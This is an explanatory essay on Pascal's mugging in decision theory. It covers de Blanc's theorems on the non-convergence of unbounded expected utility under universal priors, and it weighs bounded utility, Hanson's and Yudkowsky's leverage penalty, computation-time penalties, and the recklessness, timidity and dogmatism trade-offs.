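The problem requires a number that is both huge and simple to describe. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger offers a quintillion happy days. That is only 10^18, so if the exception adds more than 60 bits to the program, the expected gain falls below one day. For most numbers N, the universal prior penalizes the claim enough by itself, because specifying N takes about log N bits or more, which gives the claim a weight of about 1/N or less. The penalty is too small for numbers like 3↑↑↑3, which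 can be described in far fewer than log N bits.

The stranger might instead kill all these people if he gets the money, but the two possibilities would cancel only if they balanced to within about one part in 3↑↑↑3. People do what they say they will do at least slightly more often than the opposite, and any such difference, multiplied by the stakes, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

### Why the sum has no value

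An agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to talk to strangers, because the hypotheses are in its prior whether or not anyone mentions them. If the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper limit, its expected utility fails to converge.

1. For any whole number i, a program can search through the possible outcomes until it finds one with a utility of at least 4^i.
2. A clause that makes this outcome happen consists of c bits of fixed instructions and the number i. Naming i takes at most about log i + 2 log log i bits.
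3. The weight of the i-th hypothesis is therefore at least about 2^−c / (i · (log i)^2).
4. Weight times utility is at least about 2^−c · 4^i / (i · (log i)^2). Each step from i to i + 1 multiplies the numerator by 4 and, once i is large, the denominator by barely more than 1, so these products grow without limit.
5. An infinite sum can converge only if its terms approach zero.

With 150 bits of fixed instructions, the first few terms look harmless:

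| i | Bits to name i | Log of the utility | Log of weight times utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 20 | −137 |
| 100 | 12 | 200 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 2,000 | 1,833 |

A longer clause only delays the growth. The utility 4^i is exponential in i, and i is exponential in the number of bits used to write it. The utility therefore grows doubly exponentially with program length, while the weight shrinks only exponentially.

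We can't avoid the problem by looking only at the difference between two actions. Suppose the clauses with even i reward paying the stranger and those with odd i reward refusing. Each term is eventually almost four times as large as the one before and larger than all earlier terms combined, so the running total changes sign at every step. What the agent should do then depends on which clause we count last. Prediction doesn't have this problem, because a hypothesis can't contribute more than its own weight to a probability.

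### De Blanc's theorems

The mathematician Peter de Blanc turned this argument into two theorems. The first, which de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved, concerns an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has three conditions:

- The hypotheses include every computable function that fits the known inputs and outputs.
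- The prior gives each of these functions at least a positive weight that a program can calculate from the function's number in a list of all programs. The prior itself need not be computable.
- The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

The expected utility of every untried input is then an infinite sum that does not converge. For a computable utility function, expected utilities therefore converge if and only if the function is bounded.

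The proof uses a function B that outgrows every computable function. B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs returns on the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. For each j, de Blanc takes the program that returns B(j) and converts it into a hypothesis that agrees with all known data and then produces an outcome worth at least B(j). Because the conversion is mechanical, the new hypothesis has a weight of at least 1/q(j), where q is a computable function. B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many j, and each time, the sum gains a term of at least 1 in absolute value.

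The other theorem covers an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) again assumes that every computable environment has a positive weight with a computable lower bound. Utility now depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. Suppose a program can compute lower bounds on utility from finite beginnings of such sequences, and that these bounds have no upper limit among the sequences compatible with the past. Then the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined. If the same holds for losses, it is minus infinity or undefined, and if both hold, it is undefined.

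These theorems cover far harsher priors than the universal one. No penalty that a program can calculate from the text of a hypothesis is steep enough to make expected utility converge. In an example by de Blanc, program number i gets a weight of 2^−i. There are about 2^L programs of up to L bits, so a program of L bits can have a weight as small as 2^−(2^L), and expected utility still fails to converge.

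De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. We could let utility depend on something other than perceptions, so that the theorem doesn't apply, but convergence still isn't guaranteed. We could shrink the class of hypotheses by ruling out some computable worlds in advance. We could also use an uncomputable utility function, or a bounded one.

His example of an uncomputable function sets the utility of a sequence equal to its Kolmogorov complexity. He states that expected utility is then finite, which is true for the prior with weights 2^−i but not for the universal prior. A sequence that encodes a number n and then repeats a single symbol has complexity of about K(n). By the bound on K(n), its weight times its utility under the universal prior is at least about 1/(n log n), and the sum of these terms over n grows without limit.

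### Bounded utility

If utility lies between 0 and B, expected utility can't exceed B, so it always converges. The bound also stops the mugger if B is small enough relative to the exception's length penalty. If the exception adds a 1,000-bit clause and five dollars is worth one unit of utility, the agent refuses as long as B is below 2^1000. If B is larger than that, the agent still pays, even though the sum converges.

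The standard theorems about rational choice support a bound on utility. Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, imply that utility is bounded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms allow unbounded utilities, but they guarantee that the agent maximises expected utility only when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, and under a universal prior every action has infinitely many.

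Ordinary preferences seem to support the same conclusion. The blogger Alex Mennen compares a guaranteed future with 10^100 happy people to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If utility is proportional to the number of happy people, the gamble has ten times the expected utility. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the guaranteed future.

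But a bound on utility has odd consequences for agents that have nearly reached it. Let the utility of N happy lives be 1 − 2^(−N/10^10). With 10^12 lives, the agent's utility is 2^−100 below the maximum. It would therefore turn down any increase in the number of lives, however large, that carried a risk above 2^−100 of losing everyone. The value of a life also depends on how many people live elsewhere. If the agent discovered 100 billion more people on an unreachable planet, each life on Earth would be worth 1/1,024 as much to it, relative to anything else it values.

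A bound on utility also doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 for never pressing it. Utility is bounded, but waiting one more step is always better and waiting forever is worst, so no policy is optimal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and requires them to be continuous, which rules out such cases. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, it also implies that utility is bounded.

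### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the prior instead. In a world with N people, at most a few can each control the fate of all the others, so a randomly chosen person has only about a 1/N chance of being in that position. If a prior includes this factor, the stakes and the improbability cancel, and an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people is worth about as much as a chance to save one. Yudkowsky (2013) named this factor the leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* and called Hanson's reason for it the best he had heard.

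We can also explain the penalty by the extra program length needed to identify the observer. A program that predicts your observations has to specify whose observations to print, and picking out an arbitrary person among N lowers its weight by a factor of about N. On this interpretation, bystanders who overhear the mugger have no reason to be more credulous than his victim, even though they have no power over anyone, because being near such an event is almost as rare as taking part in it.

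However, the universal prior doesn't require log N bits to specify every person. A program can pick out the victim as "the person on whose choice all the others depend" in a few dozen bits, whatever N is. We have to divide each world's weight equally among its inhabitants to get a real leverage penalty, and this changes the prior. De Blanc's theorems may then no longer apply, because the number of inhabitants can grow faster than any computable function of the program's number, which leaves the weights without a computable lower bound.

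The factor 1/N isn't enough by itself. If every claim to save N people had a probability of exactly 1/N, each would contribute one life to the expected total, and adding up the claims for all N would give 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. A victim could also haggle. Yudkowsky imagines one who offers a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives, since the smaller claim is 500 times as probable and the expected benefit is still one life. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the ordinary penalty for length. A hypothesis H in which one person can save N others then contributes

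N · 2^−K(H) / N = 2^−K(H)

lives, and by Kraft's inequality these contributions add up to at most 1.

### Charging for computation time

*Pascal's Mugging* also considers penalizing programs for their running time. If we divide each program's weight by its running time, and simulating N people takes at least N steps, the N cancels as it does with the leverage penalty. De Blanc's condition also fails here, because no program can calculate from another program's text how long that program might run.

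Yudkowsky called this penalty a hack and asked whether explanations that need more computation are really less likely. Suppose that simulating distant galaxies takes 10^40 times as many steps as painting points of light on a backdrop. The penalty on real galaxies is then 133 bits. If the backdrop program needs 100 extra bits to specify what to paint, the prior still favors the backdrop by 33 bits. No observation could change this if the backdrop copies everything our telescopes record.

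The penalty on computation time also helps only when valuable outcomes take a long time to compute. If an agent's utility is the number shown on a display, a program can print "3↑↑↑3" in a few steps.

### How much evidence a googolplex needs

*Pascal's Muggle* describes a victim who can't recognize that the mugger is telling the truth. The title refers to the muggles of the Harry Potter novels, people without magic who usually fail to notice it. The mugger now offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100). The victim applies the leverage penalty and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky to reveal himself sitting at a console with a green button. The victim admits that the mugger has strange powers but still gives a negligible probability to his claim about the lives.

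This follows from adding up the bits:

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Bits of evidence for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-bit exception | about 10^−6 | 20 |
| Humans decide the fate of 10^80 future lives | about 10^−68 | 226 |
| A 1,000-bit exception | about 10^−301 | 1,000 |
| One person can save a googolplex of lives | 10^−(10^100) | 3.3 × 10^100 |

Yudkowsky assumes that a person receives a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. The person then receives about 3 × 10^15 bits of data, each providing at most 40 bits of evidence, for a total of about 10^17 bits of evidence. No human life could therefore contain enough evidence for the claim in the last row. For a k-bit exception, k bits of evidence always bring it to even odds with the base rule, but an illusion or a fraud may explain the same evidence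 in fewer bits, as the colluding witnesses did.

The penalty also leads people to reject ordinary scientific findings. In an example from the same post, a physicist finds simple equations that fit petabytes of telescope data on dark energy. Her colleague calculates that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Everyone alive today would then have enormous leverage, so he applies the penalty and rejects the equations, however well they fit the data.

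For stakes the size of the visible universe, the penalty is much milder. The figure of 10^−68 in the table comes from a hundred billion humans, each living for up to a century, who may decide what happens to 10^80 centuries of future life. Looking around a room easily provides 226 bits of evidence that one is a human on Earth, if nearly all the other lives involve different experiences. Yudkowsky therefore denies that a leverage penalty requires modesty about efforts to protect humanity's future.

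### What to do when the sky opens

*Pascal's Muggle* proposes two ways to handle evidence under the penalty. One is to apply Bayes' rule and multiply the resulting probability by the number of lives at stake. If the hole in the sky is a billion times as likely under the mugger's story as otherwise, the probability of saving 3↑↑↑3 people rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3. The expected benefit is then a billion lives, so the victim pays. The result depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number of lives promised. Yudkowsky still found it suspicious, because the victim pays while practically certain that the money does no good.

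Yudkowsky himself would stop trusting his prior. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 10^−100 and then sees evidence of ten billion to one in its favour should suspect that his prior was wrong, rather than settle on 10^−90. Yudkowsky compares this to giving a mathematical theorem a probability of 50 per cent, then seeing a short proof and realising that the axioms implied it all along. Such a revision breaks the rules for an ideal Bayesian, but people with limited computing power can't follow those rules perfectly. He adds that the evidence has to actually appear, so a mugger can't prompt this revision by asking his victim to imagine it.

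Mennen objects to this last condition. The probability of a claim is at least the probability of some evidence times the probability of the claim given that evidence. Suppose we think a hole will appear in the sky with probability 10^−12, and that seeing it would raise the probability of the mugger's story to 1 in 1,000. Then the story already has a probability of at least 10^−15. Anyone who can work this out in advance never had a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help, because thinking of the proof is enough to change one's mind about the theorem.

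He also tests the penalty with a side bet. After opening the sky, the mugger mentions that if his story is true, some unlikely fact X is also true, and a third party offers a bet on X at long odds. Most people would consider the bet, but someone who really assigned the story a probability near 1/3↑↑↑3 would ignore the mugger's remark.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, would refuse at first and pay once the sky opens, but he reasons about policies instead of applying a leverage penalty. If people pay for bare claims, liars will make such claims, and they can name any number they like. Tearing open the sky costs more than five dollars, so paying after such a display doesn't attract cheats. He keeps one part of the penalty, which is that evidence of unusual influence is often misleading and we should discount it accordingly.

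The argument that paying a mugger attracts liars explains well why sensible people refuse, but it is incomplete for an agent with unbounded utility. Attracting liars does harm on an ordinary scale, in money and lives, whereas 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake if the first mugger is honest. Unless the probability that he is honest is already close to 1/3↑↑↑3, that possibility outweighs the harm from all the liars on Earth. Mowshowitz replies that other agents who reason the same way, including those in the simulated worlds, also follow the policy, so its effects may be equally vast. Nobody has calculated which effect is larger.

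Counting such agents creates a new difficulty. In *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen considers a world with N copies of you and no honest muggers, where N is 3↑↑↑3. Paying costs many copies five dollars. He then adds a less probable world with N^2 copies, where N of them meet honest muggers who each control N lives. Only one copy in N has this power, as the leverage penalty demands, but a policy of paying saves N^2 lives. A world with N^2 copies and no honest muggers reverses the result, a world with N^3 copies can reverse it again, and so on. Mennen compares the total to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which has no value. The formula that combined the two penalties converged because it counted the effect of one person's action. Adding up a policy's effects on all copies multiplies by the number of copies, which cancels the division by N.

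There may be a way to keep the division. Yudkowsky suggests that each universe has a share of reality in proportion to 2^−K, which is split among its inhabitants. He calls this "magical reality fluid" to mark how little he understands it. Mennen agrees that expected utility would converge if lives counted in proportion to such shares, since the total share is finite. But utility would then be bounded too. For an agent whose own share is 10^−100, everything together could matter at most 10^100 times as much as the agent itself. Mennen sees no strong reason to think that reality comes in shares, and in an infinite, uniform universe there may be no place that is easier to specify than any other.

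### Recklessness, timidity and dogmatism

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs has uncomfortable consequences. Suppose you have one year to live. You may trade this for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then trade again, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worthwhile, but after 50,000 trades you have about a 2 in 10^22 chance of living 10^50,000 years, and otherwise you die now.

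Someone who accepts every trade and holds that "better than" carries over from one trade to the next must prefer this gamble to the certain year. Beckstead and Thomas call this view reckless. Someone with a timid view rejects at least one trade, and so turns down an enormous gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. The remaining option is to give up transitivity, accepting every trade but denying that the last gamble is better than the first. Unbounded expected utility is reckless, and the agent that refused any risk above 2^−100 was timid.

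People sometimes take *Pascal's mugging* as a reason to ignore tiny probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that some probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, but says that any cut-off is partly arbitrary. The cut-off also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Every possible sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2^−1000, so a rule that ignored probabilities that small would ignore every possible result.

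A more promising defence is to accept recklessness in principle but deny that the huge payoffs are ever probable enough to require a reckless choice. If Pascal gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of delivering, the mugger can promise 2,000 times as much, but Pascal can then lower his estimate. Lowering the probability as the promised reward grows involves no contradiction, and the leverage penalty gives a reason to do it.

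This defence works less well when the large stakes follow from the base rule rather than from an exception to it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. A man in a pub asks for a pint and argues that small everyday acts have some minute chance of affecting the whole of humanity's future. His argument requires no exception to physics, so a low prior on exceptions doesn't count against it.

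The main objection to very low credences is that they prevent learning, as they did for the victim under the torn sky and for the physicist's colleague. Philosophers call such a belief dogmatic. Mennen's inequality shows how closely dogmatism and recklessness are connected. Let e be the most convincing evidence a person could ever see, and let N be the number of lives at stake. If utility is proportional to lives and saving one is worth five dollars, then refusing the bare offer requires

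P(e) · P(claim given e) ≤ P(claim) ≤ 1/N.

With P(e) at 10^−12, an offer of 10^30 lives forces the probability after seeing e down to 10^−18 or less. For 3↑↑↑3 lives, that probability is practically zero. An agent with unbounded utility must therefore either pay for some promises without evidence or refuse to believe some truths whatever it sees. The universal prior lets the agent learn such truths, because it penalizes a claim for its length and not for its importance. An agent that combines this prior with a bounded utility function can refuse the mugger at first and still believe him after enough evidence, but it will be timid about some very large gains.
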